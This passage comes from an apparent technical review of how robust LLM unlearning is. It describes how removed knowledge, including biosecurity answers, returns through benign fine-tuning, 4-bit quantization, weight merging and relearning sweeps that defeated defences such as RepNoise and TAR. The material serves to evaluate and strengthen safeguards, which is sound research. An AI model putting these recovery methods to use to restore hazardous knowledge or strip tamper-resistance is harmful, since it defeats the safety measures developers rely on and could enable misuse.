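| NPO with ILU | 27.2 | 44.3 | 54.7 | 57.1 |
| IDK-AP | 35.2 | 40.4 | 47.3 | 41.1 |
| Gradient difference | 26.4 | 54.1 | 24.9 | 54.7 |

School mathematics contains no biology, so the training could not have taught the answers. The RMU model's general score was high before the training and fell slightly afterwards, so the training cannot have raised the biology score by repairing general damage to the model. The biology score must have risen because the knowledge was still in the weights.

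For the model unlearned with gradient difference, however, the general score rose by 30 points, about as much as the biology score. As with other badly damaged models, some of the biology gain may come only from repaired general ability.

The mathematics result does not fit a theory that recovery always needs a shared subject or sentence structure. The unlearning method may explain the difference. Yoon and colleagues tested gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB, which alternates between pushing the model's outputs away from the original model's on the forget set and repairing them on the retain set. All three methods work on the model's outputs, while RMU disrupts the activations at one layer. Many kinds of training may undo that disruption, but restoring a suppressed answer pattern may take more specific data. No experiment so far has tested all of these methods against the same range of training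 data.

### Right answers without sound reasoning

A multiple-choice score can rise without the model being able to use the knowledge. Both NPO models in the mathematics experiment still wrote incoherent text after their scores rose.

The researcher also examined the explanations the two RMU models gave when their answers changed to the correct ones. The explanation supported the new answer in only 40 percent of cases for the RMU model and 47 percent for the version with ILU. In the rest, it contradicted the answer or did not support it. Most of these answers had been recovered by another technique, not by training on mathematics, but a smaller check after the mathematics training showed a similar pattern.

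Damage from unlearning explains some of the poor reasoning. On questions that the models had answered correctly all along, only 60 to 63 percent of the explanations supported the choice. The explanations for the newly correct answers were worse, but by less than one would conclude from the figures of 40 and 47 percent alone.

Hu and colleagues found a larger gap between the recovery of multiple-choice and written answers with RMU on Zephyr-7B. Training on background text raised multiple-choice accuracy from 30.9 to 48.1 percent, close to the original 51.8. The grade for written answers rose only from 1.89 to 2.24, compared with 5.92 for the original model, and many of the answers repeated one token. When Hu and colleagues also reset the weights that RMU had altered, the grade reached 4.84, but multiple-choice accuracy dropped to 40.3 percent.

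A higher multiple-choice score after further training still helps show whether the knowledge was removed, if the training could not have taught the answers and the model's general ability has not changed. Written answers matter more for judging misuse, because a person seeking help needs an explanation and has no list of options to choose from. A tester should therefore report both, and compare the written answers with those the unlearned model gave before the training.

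### Choosing data for the test

The closer the training data is to the forgotten material, the more likely it is to reveal hidden knowledge, but the harder it is to rule out that the data taught the model the answers. It therefore makes sense to start with distant data, such as mathematics or general conversation. If the knowledge returns, the result is clear because the data didn't hint at the answers. If it doesn't return, the tester should try closer data, because one harmless dataset's failure to restore the knowledge is only weak evidence that another would fail too.

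Suppose the forget set contains "The World Health Organization dates from 1948." A sentence with the same subject would be "The World Health Organization has its headquarters in Geneva," and one with the same form would be "The Universal Postal Union dates from 1874." Yoon and colleagues would have missed nearly everything they found on TOFU if they had tested only with sentences that share a subject. Testing only with sentences that share a form might miss links like the one between "Anthony" and "Mark". The tester should try each kind separately and then both together, since an ordinary update may contain both.

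The training text should imitate the form of the forget set, which may differ from the form of the test questions. In the enzyme experiment, Yoon and colleagues also trained the model on nonsense questions and answers that looked like the test. This restored much less knowledge than training on the altered passage did. An outside tester who does not know what the forget set looked like should try articles, questions and answers, and short statements.

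Searching for the exact words isn't enough to check the data for answers. Hu and colleagues used a language model as a filter because GPT-4 sometimes included answers in the data even when told not to. If a retrained reference model is available, training it on the same data is a better check. Such a model usually doesn't exist for facts from pretraining, which is another reason to start with data from a distant subject.

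Testers should also train the model for the same number of steps on each dataset and take measurements along the way. If the number of steps differs, they may mistake an effect of the amount of training for an effect of the kind of data, as in *BLUR*. If they measure only at the end, they may miss an answer that was recovered and then disappeared again, as "Le Petit Sultan" did.

### What accidental recovery means for developers

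If a developer removes a subject from a model, tests it and then continues training, the test result may no longer hold. Training on school mathematics more than doubled the RMU model's biology score, and a developer who then checked only its mathematics and general ability would have missed the increase. Developers therefore have to repeat the test for removed knowledge after every update, even those that seem unrelated to the subject.

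Developers can also run the test in advance with the data they plan to train on next, which is more informative than using a standard benign dataset because it reproduces the actual risk. The amount of training should match the planned update too. Most of the experiments described here used small datasets and short runs, and because recovery can rise and then fall as training continues, their results may not hold for a much longer update.

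Unlearning after all other training avoids the problem only until the developer next updates the model or a customer fine-tunes it. A company that offers fine-tuning through an interface could reject data about the forgotten subject, but Yoon and colleagues point out that this filter would let through data that resembles the forgotten text only in sentence structure. Rejecting that data too would turn away customers with harmless requests.

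Hu and colleagues note that when a company runs a model on its own servers, prompt filters might stop this kind of attack even when the knowledge has returned. Once a developer has published the weights, other people decide what to train the model on and whether to test it afterwards. Some of them could restore the removed knowledge without intending to or ever finding out.

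## Testing by quantization and other small changes to the weights

Quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, can bring back forgotten knowledge without even the unrelated training, such as on school mathematics, that can restore forgotten biology. Developers usually release a model's weights in 16 bits each. Storing them in 4 bits makes the model about four times smaller, so people routinely do this to run models on cheaper hardware. Quantization by simple rounding has an unusual advantage as a test of removal because it uses no data and so cannot teach the model an answer. Anything the model knows afterwards must already have been in its weights.

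### What rounding does to a small edit

Rounding to N bits limits each weight to one of about 2^N evenly spaced values. For a group of weights w, the distance between neighboring values, called the step, is

Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1),

and each weight moves to the nearest multiple of Δ. If the largest weight in the group is 0.08, the step is 0.08/8 = 0.01 at 4 bits and 0.08/128 = 0.000625 at 8 bits. At 4 bits, every weight between 0.015 and 0.025 becomes 0.02.

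Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 0.0210 to 0.0211. Both values round to 0.02, so the edit disappears. A change from 0.02495 to 0.02505 is just as small, but it crosses the boundary at 0.025, so the rounded weight jumps from 0.02 to 0.03.

To see how often an edit crosses a boundary, assume that a weight is equally likely to lie anywhere in its interval, which has width Δ. An upward edit of size δ, smaller than Δ, crosses the upper boundary only if the weight started within δ of it. The same holds for a downward edit and the lower boundary. The probability is therefore

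P(rounded value changes) = |δ| / Δ.

If unlearning changed every weight by 0.0001, only 0.0001/0.01 = 1 percent of the weights would round to a different value at 4 bits, so the unlearned model and the original would still have 99 percent of their weights in common. At 8 bits, 0.0001/0.000625 = 16 percent would round to a different value.

Real edits can be even smaller. *QUAIL* (Mishra and Mehreen, 2026) measured them in a model with seven billion weights that had unlearned BBC news articles by gradient difference. The average change was 0.00003, and 83 percent of the weights had not changed. When each weight matrix was rounded with its own step size, 99.94 percent of the weights had the same rounded value as in the original model at 4 bits, and 99.00 percent did at 8 bits.

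### Forgotten text returns at 4 bits

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how quantization affects unlearned models in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. (They are a different team from the one that devised NPO.) They used the two datasets of the MUSE benchmark, with one model fine-tuned on the news articles and another on the Harry Potter novels. They applied gradient ascent and NPO, each alone, with ordinary training on the retain set, and with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on that set. They then rounded the unlearned models' weights to 8 or 4 bits and tested the models again without further training.

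MUSE's verbatim score measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how closely a model's continuation of a forgotten passage matches the real text. The table shows this score for the Harry Potter novels.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained reference | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
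| Gradient ascent with prediction penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| NPO with retain training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO with prediction penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

At full precision, all six unlearned models scored below the retrained reference. Rounding the weights to 8 bits changed the scores little, but at 4 bits three of the models could again recite much of the text. The reference's score fell slightly, so rounding does not by itself make a model better at reciting the novels. On the news articles, both models with a prediction penalty came within half a point of the rounded original model.

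Gradient ascent alone passes the test only because it ruined the model, which also scored zero on questions about the retained material. NPO alone did the same kind of damage, but rounding the weights to 4 bits partly reversed both the damage and the forgetting. On the news articles, that model's score rose from 0 to 27.9 on questions about retained material and from 0 to 25.4 on forgotten material.

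Two other quantization methods, GPTQ and AWQ, use sample text to reduce the harm that rounding does to a model. Here they gave almost the same results as simple rounding. For gradient ascent with a prediction penalty, the verbatim score on the news articles was 33.8 with simple rounding, 33.7 with AWQ and 33.2 with GPTQ.

Zhang and colleagues also used the RWKU benchmark to test models trained to unlearn facts about famous people. The original model scored 76.4 on questions about these people. Gradient ascent lowered the score to 27.6, and rounding the weights to 4 bits raised it to 49.3. For a model trained to say that it didn't know, rounding raised the score from 25.7 to 47.3. The NPO model's score rose only from 36.1 to 42.7, so the size of the effect depends on the method and the data.

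### What to divide by

The size of a recovery also depends on what the score is compared with. For gradient ascent with a prediction penalty, 4-bit quantization raised the verbatim score on the novels from 13.0 to 75.6 and the score on questions about them from 15.1 to 34.6. The table gives each 4-bit score as a share of the original model's score.

| Comparison | Reciting text | Answering questions |
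|---|---|---|
| Original model at full precision | 76% | 58% |
| Original model at 4 bits | 89% | 94% |
| Original model at 4 bits, after subtracting the 4-bit reference from both scores | 86% | 83% |

For recitation, the last figure is (75.6 − 13.6)/(85.3 − 13.6). It is the best of the three because it compares models at the same precision and excludes what a model could do without having seen the novels. In the first comparison, part of the loss is unrelated to unlearning, because rounding also lowered the original model's score on the questions, from 59.4 to 36.8.

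In the paper's best-known result, Zhang and colleagues report that methods that protect the model's usefulness left an average of 21 percent of the knowledge meant to be forgotten in place at full precision and 83 percent at 4 bits. These figures match their scores if the 21 percent is measured against the original model at full precision and the 83 percent against the original model at 4 bits. If both are measured against the full-precision original, the rise is from 21 to 62 percent.

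Neither version subtracts the reference model's score. At full precision, the unlearned models scored below the reference on average. After rounding, they scored 69 percent of the way from the rounded reference to the rounded original. The failure is still severe, but less so than it appears from the 83 percent figure.

The full-precision scores are less certain than the 4-bit ones. For gradient ascent with a prediction penalty, Zhang and colleagues report a full-precision verbatim score of 13.0 in their main results but 23.8 in a later comparison. Rounding the weights raised the score by more than 50 points from either figure.

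### Why the knowledge returns

Zhang and colleagues attribute the recovery to how little unlearning changes the weights. Unlearning methods often use a learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) of 0.00001 or less, compared with a peak of 0.0003 for training Llama 3 8B. Retain losses also keep the weights close to their old values. Rounding therefore makes the unlearned model very similar to the rounded original model, which still has most of the original's knowledge.

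This explanation fits the results at 4 bits but is incomplete. In the worked example, the 1 percent of weights that cross a boundary each move by a full step of 0.01, 100 times the size of the edit, so the average change over all the weights is still 0.0001. Rounding replaces many tiny changes with a few large, scattered ones, which together may preserve the edit's effect on the model's answers.

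The 8-bit results support the same conclusion. Mishra and Mehreen found that 99 percent of the rounded weights were identical in the unlearned and original models at 8 bits, yet the 8-bit models of Zhang and colleagues behaved almost exactly as they had at full precision. The comparison is loose because practical 8-bit formats use a separate rounding step size for smaller groups of weights, which preserves more of the edits.

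*Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) provides stronger evidence that rounding doesn't always erase small edits. The edits made by existing unlearning methods were 47 to 828 times smaller than the narrowest gap between the values of NF4, a common 4-bit format with unevenly spaced values. Yet NPO lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on WMDP's chemistry questions from 53.3 to 25.3 percent, and accuracy was still only 22.7 percent after rounding. The unlearned model scored 53.8 percent on general questions, compared with 60.3 for the original, so severe damage to the model doesn't explain the result.

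Across the six existing methods they tested on WMDP, rounding changed Llama's accuracy by −2.7 to +5.0 percentage points. The largest rise on Qwen-3-8B was 13.3 points. Even on the Harry Potter text, Llama regained at most 1.1 points. Zhang and colleagues therefore show that quantization can restore most of the forgotten material, but not that it usually does. The two studies differ in their models, data and scoring, so it is unclear which difference explains the different results.

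Whether forgetting survives quantization also depends on how well it withstands disturbance. Rounding discards most of the edits, and it also moves every weight by up to half a step. In the worked example, the average movement is 0.0025, or 25 times the edit. In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) moved an unlearned model's weights in two random directions and plotted the loss. The loss changed much more steeply on the forget set than on the retain set. A disturbance could therefore undo the forgetting while leaving the model's other abilities mostly intact, as 4-bit rounding does, though the plot covers only one case.

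### Making the edits larger

Because rounding can remove small edits, Zhang and colleagues propose a method called SURE that makes larger ones, using a learning rate about ten times higher. Large edits can badly damage a model, so SURE confines them to selected modules, the building blocks of each layer. It computes how strongly the forget loss depends on each module's weights and updates only the modules where this dependence is strongest, such as the top 10 or 1 percent.

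Adding SURE to gradient ascent with a prediction penalty lowered the verbatim score on the novels at 4 bits from 75.6 to 16.4, but it also lowered the score on questions about the retained material from 51.3 to 35.5. When SURE was added to gradient ascent with retain training, the score on a general trivia test fell from 6.7 to zero. Using SURE without selecting modules usually gave even worse results. Zhang and colleagues also say that the method is very sensitive to its settings.

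A model can also recite less of a text while still knowing as much about it. Combining SURE with NPO and a prediction penalty lowered the verbatim score at 4 bits from 70.9 to 16.1. But the model still scored 36.9 on questions about the novels, about the same as the rounded original, which had unlearned nothing and scored 36.8.

### Methods from 2026

QUAIL, the method of Mishra and Mehreen, tries to make unlearning survive rounding by changing the model's outputs. It works on logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. For K possible tokens, it adds the loss

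(1/K) × Σ max(0, m/2 − |z′ₖ − zₖ|),

where z and z′ are the logits of the original and unlearned models on a forget-set example, and m is a margin, set to 1. The loss reaches zero when every logit has moved by at least 0.5. Mishra and Mehreen reason that moving the logits this far requires weight changes large enough to cross rounding boundaries. That doesn't follow, because billions of tiny weight changes can add up to a large change in the output.

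Their results do not support the claim either. On the news articles at 4 bits, the original model had a verbatim score of 36.2, and ordinary gradient difference scored 24.4. The versions with the added loss scored between 24.2 and 37.0. The setting that Mishra and Mehreen single out as the best scored 35.0, close to the original model. On a set of tweets, the unlearned models scored slightly higher than the original even before rounding, so the unlearning had already failed.

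KUDA (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes activations, as RMU does. It first estimates which layers contribute most to recalling facts, then updates one weight matrix in each of a few neighboring layers. The forget loss turns the activations on forget-set text away from their original direction. Before applying each update, KUDA removes the part that would most affect how the model processes retain-set text.

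Fang and colleagues found no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits. On the novels, the verbatim score was 0.05 at full precision and 1.56 at 4 bits. On WMDP's biosecurity questions, Zephyr-7B scored 29.9 percent before rounding and 29.3 percent after. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 29.2 to 25.5 percent, but its general score also dropped, from 60.6 to 52.9. Without a rounded copy of the original model for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of that drop rounding would normally cause.

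Two other papers report improvements at 4 bits. Wang and colleagues simulate rounding during unlearning, but only for the weights where the forgetting seems most fragile, and they update only the layers that matter most for forgetting. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) introduces MASC and tests it on the same benchmark. The table compares 4-bit scores on the news articles. A good method should come close to the retrained reference in all three columns.

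| 4-bit model | Reciting forgotten text | Questions on forgotten text | Questions on retained text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.2 | 54.4 | 48.2 |
| Retrained reference | 18.5 | 36.0 | 46.5 |
| Gradient ascent with prediction penalty | 33.8 | 50.9 | 45.8 |
| The same with SURE | 19.3 | 34.6 | 32.5 |
| The same with the method of Wang and colleagues | 22.2 | 33.0 | 38.9 |
| QUAIL, lowest verbatim score | 24.2 | 47.4 | 45.6 |
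| KUDA | 7.9 | 0.4 | 49.1 |
| MASC | 5.8 | 28.8 | – |

SURE and the method of Wang and colleagues come close to the reference on the forgotten articles but lose more of the knowledge they were meant to keep. Under AWQ and GPTQ, Wang and colleagues' method scored a few points higher on forgotten material, but still well below gradient ascent with a prediction penalty alone. Rounding raised MASC's score on questions about the forgotten articles by 9.4 points, but the score stayed below the reference's.

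KUDA keeps the retained knowledge, but it scores only 0.4 on forgotten questions, while a model that never saw the articles scores 36.0. KUDA must therefore be preventing answers that such a model could give. Retraining without the articles would not produce so low a score, but the score does not prove that the forgotten facts are still in the weights.

### Noise, pruning and merging

Other small changes to the weights can serve as recovery tests. The simplest is to add a random number to each weight. Like rounding, this noise supplies no information about the forgotten facts. The tester can increase the noise gradually and check whether the forgotten answers return before the model's general ability collapses. Because the noise is random, the tester should repeat the test several times at each level. The tester should also run the same test on the original model and the reference, if there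 is one.

Adding noise to the weights could also help to explain a failure at 4 bits. Rounding errors spread evenly over an interval of width Δ have a standard deviation of about 0.29Δ, or 0.0029 in the worked example. Noise of that size disturbs the model about as much as rounding does but leaves the edits in place. If the knowledge comes back under noise too, the forgetting was fragile, and the loss of small edits cannot be the only cause. The closest thing to such a test here is a plot by Wang and colleagues. It shows that random changes to the weights strongly affect the forget loss, but it doesn't show whether the model gives the forgotten answers again.

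Pruning makes a model smaller by setting some weights to zero, often the smallest ones. If the same weight becomes zero in both the original and the unlearned model, the edit to that weight is gone. Pruning half the weights leaves the edits to the other half intact, whereas 4-bit rounding in the worked example preserves a difference between the two models in only 1 percent of the weights. We therefore expect pruning to undo less of the unlearning than 4-bit rounding does, unless the edits are concentrated in the weights that pruning removes. Pruning also damages the model, so a pruned model that fails to answer may have lost the knowledge through pruning rather than unlearning.

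Merging averages the weights of two models, usually to combine their skills. Suppose a developer makes an unlearned model and a separate mathematics model from the same original, with weights w. If unlearning changed the weights by u and the mathematics training changed them by v, the average is

w + u/2 + v/2.

The merged model has only half of the unlearning edit, so knowledge that took the full edit to suppress could return, even though nobody meant to reverse the unlearning.

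Unlike rounding or noise, merging can add the forgotten facts back, because the second model may contain them. Correct answers from a merged model therefore don't prove that the unlearned weights still held those facts. For comparison, a tester needs to merge the retrained reference with the same second model. Recovery still matters to a developer whose users merge models, because the merged model has the knowledge whichever of the two models it came from. These predictions about pruning and merging follow from arithmetic, and only an experiment can show how much knowledge a particular model would recover.

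### Why passing at 4 bits says little about fine-tuning

Rounding moves each weight to a nearby value without regard to the effect on the model's output, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights specifically to make certain answers more probable. A model can therefore fail to produce the supposedly removed knowledge after rounding, but produce it after a little fine-tuning.

A developer can also pass the quantization test without removing any knowledge. Suppose unlearning suppresses the WHO's founding date by raising the probability of "I don't know", using weight edits of 0.0001. If the developer enlarged those edits to 0.02, they would span two full quantization steps and survive rounding. But the date would still be in the weights, and fine-tuning on other dates could bring it back.

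Sadhu and colleagues use a similar method called MANSU, which finds the layers that contribute most to the answers to be forgotten and limits unlearning to them. It then enlarges any edit smaller than the narrowest gap between 4-bit values. This helps the edits survive rounding, although a weight in a wider gap may still round back to its old 4-bit value. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions fell from 76.3 to 43.0 percent after unlearning, and to 39.0 percent after rounding. Enlarging the edits guards against rounding, but it is no reason to expect the model to resist training.

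Sadhu and colleagues also measure how much the pathways behind the forgotten answers have changed. This is more relevant to removal than whether the forgetting survives rounding of the weights. But even if a pathway has changed, further training could restore the answers, or the facts could also be stored elsewhere.

A model that passes one test may still have the knowledge in its weights. Three of the six models tested by Zhang and colleagues seemed to have forgotten the novels at 8 bits but recited much of the text at 4 bits. A model that passes at 4 bits may likewise fail under a different change, and NPO may be an example. It lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions to 44.3 percent, and Sadhu and colleagues measured 42.3 percent after rounding. But in tests by Łucki and colleagues, fine-tuning on ten retain-set examples restored most of what an NPO version of Zephyr-7B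 had lost. These were different models with different versions of NPO, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Fang and colleagues tested KUDA's robustness to quantization, an attack by prompting, and an attempt to detect whether the model had been trained on the forgotten text. They did not test its robustness to fine-tuning. Their results support using KUDA in a model that a company will quantize and keep on its own servers, but are not enough to justify releasing the weights on the assumption that the knowledge is gone.

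Quantization is still a good test to run first, because it is quick and needs no training data. If the forgotten answers return and the rounded reference model shows no similar gain, the claim of removal is false and the tester can stop. If they don't return, the tester should go on to fine-tuning. A developer should also test every format it plans to release the model in, and the common 4-bit formats that users are likely to convert it to themselves.

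## Setting the budget: sweeps, relearning curves and the worst case

Fine-tuning gives the tester many more choices than rounding a model's weights to 4 bits, and an unlearning method that withstands one combination of settings may fail under another. The tester therefore needs an attack budget, which limits the data, training steps, computing power and number of settings used in the test. Within that budget, the tester runs a sweep, repeating the test with many settings, and reports the worst case, the setting that recovers the most knowledge. Some methods that seemed to resist relearning failed when other researchers searched more widely.

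### What a budget has to specify

Papers often state the budget as a number of training steps. That number means little without the batch size, which is how many examples the model sees in each step:

steps = examples × passes / batch size.

Six passes over the 628 facts in Deeb and Roger's training group would take 942 steps with a batch size of 4, but only about 118 with a batch size of 32. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, a framework for testing open-weight models, trained for 500 steps with a batch size of 8, or 4,000 texts in all. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, trained for 1,000 steps with a batch size of up to 64, which is twice as many steps but up to sixteen times as many texts (64,000).

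The budget must also specify the learning rate and the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The same learning rate can have very different effects under two optimizers. Deeb and Roger used Lion, which moves every weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, regardless of the gradient's size. They tried six rates, each double the one before, from 0.0000001 to 0.0000032. In 100 steps at the lowest rate, a weight can move by only about 0.00001. That is a third of the average edit that Mishra and Mehreen measured in one unlearned model, so such a run could not reverse a typical edit.

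Testing at a single learning rate can make a weak unlearning method look strong. Training hardly changes the model if the rate is too low, and damages it so badly that it fails every question if the rate is too high. Suppressed knowledge shows up only at rates in between. That range may differ between the unlearned model and the original, so a tester should sweep learning rates for both.

The budget should also cover which weights the training may change. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a very common technique that uses fewer computing resources, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The format and mixture of the training text also affect how much a model relearns. For example, Chen and colleagues tested two RMU models on TOFU. The larger one, with three billion weights, relearned little from the retain set or the forget set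 alone, but a great deal from both together.

### Drawing and reading a relearning curve

A relearning curve shows the score on held-out forgotten facts after different amounts of training. The tester measures the score before training and then at intervals, which should be short at first because recovery can finish within a few dozen steps. The retrained reference and the original model get the same training so that the tester can compare their curves with the unlearned model's.

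The table gives an invented example in which methods A and B were used to unlearn the same facts. The scores are percentages of four-choice questions answered correctly.

| Training steps | Method A | Method B | Retrained reference | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 27 | 26 | 70 |
| 50 | 28 | 40 | 27 | 71 |
| 200 | 41 | 43 | 28 | 71 |
| 500 | 58 | 44 | 29 | 70 |
| 1,000 | 66 | 44 | 29 | 70 |

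The starting scores are all close to guessing, so a test without training could not distinguish the two methods from each other or from the reference. After 50 steps, A looks much better than B, because A's score has risen by 3 points and B's by 13. After 1,000 steps the order is reversed, and A has regained 91 percent of the original model's score above chance, compared with 42 percent for B.

The slope shows how fast knowledge returns, and the plateau shows how much eventually returns. B's curve rises steeply and then flattens, as expected if the method removed part of the knowledge and barely hid the rest. A's curve rises slowly but was still rising at the last measurement, so the tester stopped too early to know where it would level off. The reference gained only 3 points, so the training did not teach either model the facts.

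B's plateau could still be misleading, because the training may have damaged the model or the learning rate may have fallen so low that learning stopped. Before concluding that B removed anything, the tester should check the model's general ability and try to raise the plateau with other settings.

Another way to read the curve is to count the steps to a threshold, but the ranking of A and B then depends on the threshold chosen. If recovery means 40 percent correct, B reaches it after 50 steps and A after about 190. If it means 50 percent, A reaches it after about 360 steps and B never does.

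Dahlgren and Muhamed summarize the whole curve in one number. They point out that a model that withstands 400 steps of training is more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end at the same score. At each measurement, they multiply the model's error rate on WMDP's biosecurity questions by its average accuracy on three general tests, then take the area under the resulting curve. Including general accuracy keeps a model that has lost its general abilities from ranking high.

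The area under a relearning curve still depends on where the curve stops. In the invented example, the average score over the first 200 steps is 32.5 for A and 39.5 for B. Over 500 steps the two averages are nearly equal, and over 1,000 steps they are 52.4 for A and 43.0 for B. Small differences in area also mean little. The best of the three defended models that Dahlgren and Muhamed tested scored 0.321, only 0.005 more than an undefended model, but halving the batch size changed the undefended model's score by 0.022.

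### RepNoise and TAR under a wider search

RepNoise trains a model so that its activations on harmful text resemble random noise, which is meant to keep fine-tuning from making the model answer harmful requests. Its developers scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1. Deeb and Roger overcame RepNoise with a sweep that covered more learning rates and passes than their sweeps for other methods.

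*Representation Noising* (2024), the paper that introduced the method, had already reported warning signs in an appendix. A higher learning rate than those in its main results defeated the method and brought harmfulness to 0.74. The outcome also depended on the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples, yet the main results came from one seed. At one learning rate, the method withstood three passes over the data with seed 17 but failed after one pass with seed 7.

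Qi and colleagues reran the original test with the same model, data and settings, except that they shuffled the training examples, which the original code had not done, and repeated each run with five seeds. At two of the three learning rates, the worst run made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one. When they replaced the custom training code with a widely used package, the defense failed more consistently.

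*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), a method for making a model resist fine-tuning. TAR first suppresses the hazardous knowledge with a method similar to RMU, then repeatedly simulates a short fine-tuning attack and adjusts the weights so that the attacked model remains uncertain about the hazardous text. The researchers tested the result on biosecurity with 26 training configurations, most of them 500 steps long. Afterwards the model answered 35.2 percent of WMDP's biosecurity questions correctly on average, compared with 64.9 percent for an RMU model and 70.5 percent for the undefended model.

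Qi and colleagues repeated three of these configurations with five seeds each. In the original results, two of the three had failed completely and the third had raised accuracy only to about 45 percent. In the reruns, the best of the five runs exceeded 60 percent for all three configurations. The original figures were within the range of the reruns, so they were accurate, but they came from seeds that happened to favor the defense. Qi and colleagues quote a claim that TAR resists up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but the claim in the later version of the TAR paper is resistance to hundreds of steps.

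An average over configurations can also hide a failure. The version that Qi and colleagues examined had 28 configurations, 20 of which were variations on fine-tuning with the same dataset. Only two of the 28 used LoRA, which Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves found to break the defense. If 26 configurations leave accuracy at 27 percent and two raise it to 65 percent, the average is 29.7 percent. That looks like success, but anyone who uses one of those two configurations gets most of the knowledge back.

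To find out why TAR sometimes worked, Qi and colleagues plotted the loss during relearning. The loss jumped in the first few steps because the defended model's gradients were extremely large. They suspect that the oversized updates broke the model before it could relearn anything. When they made the start of training gentler, the loss fell smoothly and most of the accuracy returned in every run. Training on the retain set alone also restored much of the accuracy, so the knowledge was still in the weights after TAR.

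Any tester can make the same check. If the loss on the relearning text does not fall, or the model cannot answer questions about the facts it was just trained on, the training has failed, and a low score on the held-out facts is not evidence of removal.

TAR had also damaged the model. Its score on school mathematics fell from 74.4 to 4.8 percent, and it often answered harmless biology questions with nonsense. Dahlgren and Muhamed ranked it last of eleven models for this reason. Its error rate on the biosecurity questions averaged about 92 percent during training, compared with 75 percent for random guessing. A model that does so much worse than guessing is probably failing to give usable answers, so its error rate is weak evidence of what it knows.

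### A sweep for every model and attack

RepNoise and TAR failed in tests by outside researchers who adjusted the settings by hand. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) automated the search for settings. They tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, some with harmless data and some malicious. They ran 40 trials for each pair of model and attack, 7,560 in all, using Optuna, a program that chooses the next settings based on the results of earlier trials.

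From each set of 40, they kept the trial that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than 10 percent of its starting value. Without this limit, the search can select useless models. One attack on Qwen3-8B produced a model that complied with harmful requests, but its MMLU-Pro score fell from 59 to 18 percent.

Harmfulness was scored from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were. In the worst case, all 21 models scored above 0.74. Five of them were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had defended against tampering. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the model defended with it scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defenses to three models, and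 none of the defenses resisted the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities.

Whether a defense appeared to work depended on the attack budget, so a paper that tested only a weak attack could truthfully report a large improvement. Hossain and colleagues repeated one attack in a weak form, with at most 64 training steps and 2 percent harmful data. After they tuned a defense called Booster against this weak attack, harmfulness on Qwen3-8B fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, the two defenses in this comparison left harmfulness at 0.82 or more in every configuration.

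These results are about refusal, and a model that keeps refusing may still have the knowledge. The same sweep design can test removal if accuracy on held-out forgotten facts replaces harmfulness as the measure. It would also address a pattern that Hossain and colleagues take from *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Papers that propose defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but when other teams test these defenses, the best ones hold for several hundred.

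### Raw text against quiz questions

The text format used for retraining can change which of two methods looks better. Qian and colleagues' method, Layered Unlearning, trains a model to forget three groups of facts one after another. They retrained models on one group of WMDP material, either as quiz questions or as raw text, and tested them on each of the other two groups, which gives six combinations of training and test group for each format. The table shows the average and highest accuracy, in percent, over the six.

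| Method | Quiz questions, average | Quiz questions, highest | Raw text, average | Raw text, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 42.5 | 46 | 47.3 | 50 |
| Layered RMU | 38.5 | 50 | 46.5 | 54 |
| SimNPO, a variant of NPO | 50.8 | 54 | 50.5 | 55 |
| Layered SimNPO | 41.8 | 45 | 41.7 | 47 |

Layering lowers RMU's average by 4 points with quiz questions, but by less than 1 point with raw text. A tester who used only quiz questions would therefore overestimate how much layering protects RMU. The layered version of SimNPO keeps an advantage of about 9 points in both formats.

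Layered RMU protects the groups it removed first, but the group it removed last is easier to recover than with ordinary RMU. Its worst-case (highest) accuracy is therefore 4 points above that of ordinary RMU in either format. An attacker who can choose which facts to train on would prefer the layered model.

Qian and colleagues used the same training settings throughout, and they justify this by noting that those settings were enough to break ordinary RMU and SimNPO. But settings that break these older methods may be too weak for a method designed to resist relearning, as happened with RepNoise and TAR. The scores for the layered versions are therefore best read as a lower bound on what an attacker could recover.

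### Sampling error, selection and seeds

A test with few questions cannot detect a small recovery. If a model answers a fraction p of n independent questions correctly, the 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Deeb and Roger tested 157 facts in each of two runs, so n is 314. The margin is widest when p is one half, at 5.5 percentage points. A tester would need about 2,400 questions to reduce it to 2 points. The formula accounts only for chance in the selection of test facts, not for variation between training runs, which can be much larger.

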